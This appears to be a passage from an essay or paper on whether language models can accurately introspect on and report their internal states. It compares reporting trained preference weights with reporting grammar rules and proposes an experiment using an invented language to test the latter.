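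The experiment gives good reason to think that a language model can accurately report at least one kind of internal state, and that the state itself causes the report. Training can make a state reportable even when nobody trains the model to report it. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 may therefore result from where or how its method of addition is stored, rather than from a limit on all language models.

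However, preferences are much easier to report than sentence structure. Each character has five fixed weights, and the question already names the features they apply to, whereas a model has to work out for each new sentence which noun an adjective describes and who is chasing whom. Atkinson and colleagues also asked for the weights in conversations where the model had made no choice, so it was reporting a lasting disposition rather than how it had reached a particular decision. This is more like stating a rule of grammar than explaining how one has just interpreted "the librarian is easy to please".

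A similar experiment could test reports about grammar. Researchers could invent a language in which a randomly chosen rule determines which noun an adjective describes, and train a model on sentences paired with their meanings without stating the rule. At each checkpoint, they would test the model on new sentences and, in a separate conversation, ask it to state the rule. If its reports became accurate only after its interpretations did, and confining the training to early layers made the reports accurate sooner, rules for combining meanings would be reportable in the same way as preferences. If the model interpreted new sentences correctly but could never state the rule, that would be some evidence that such rules are especially hard for models to report.
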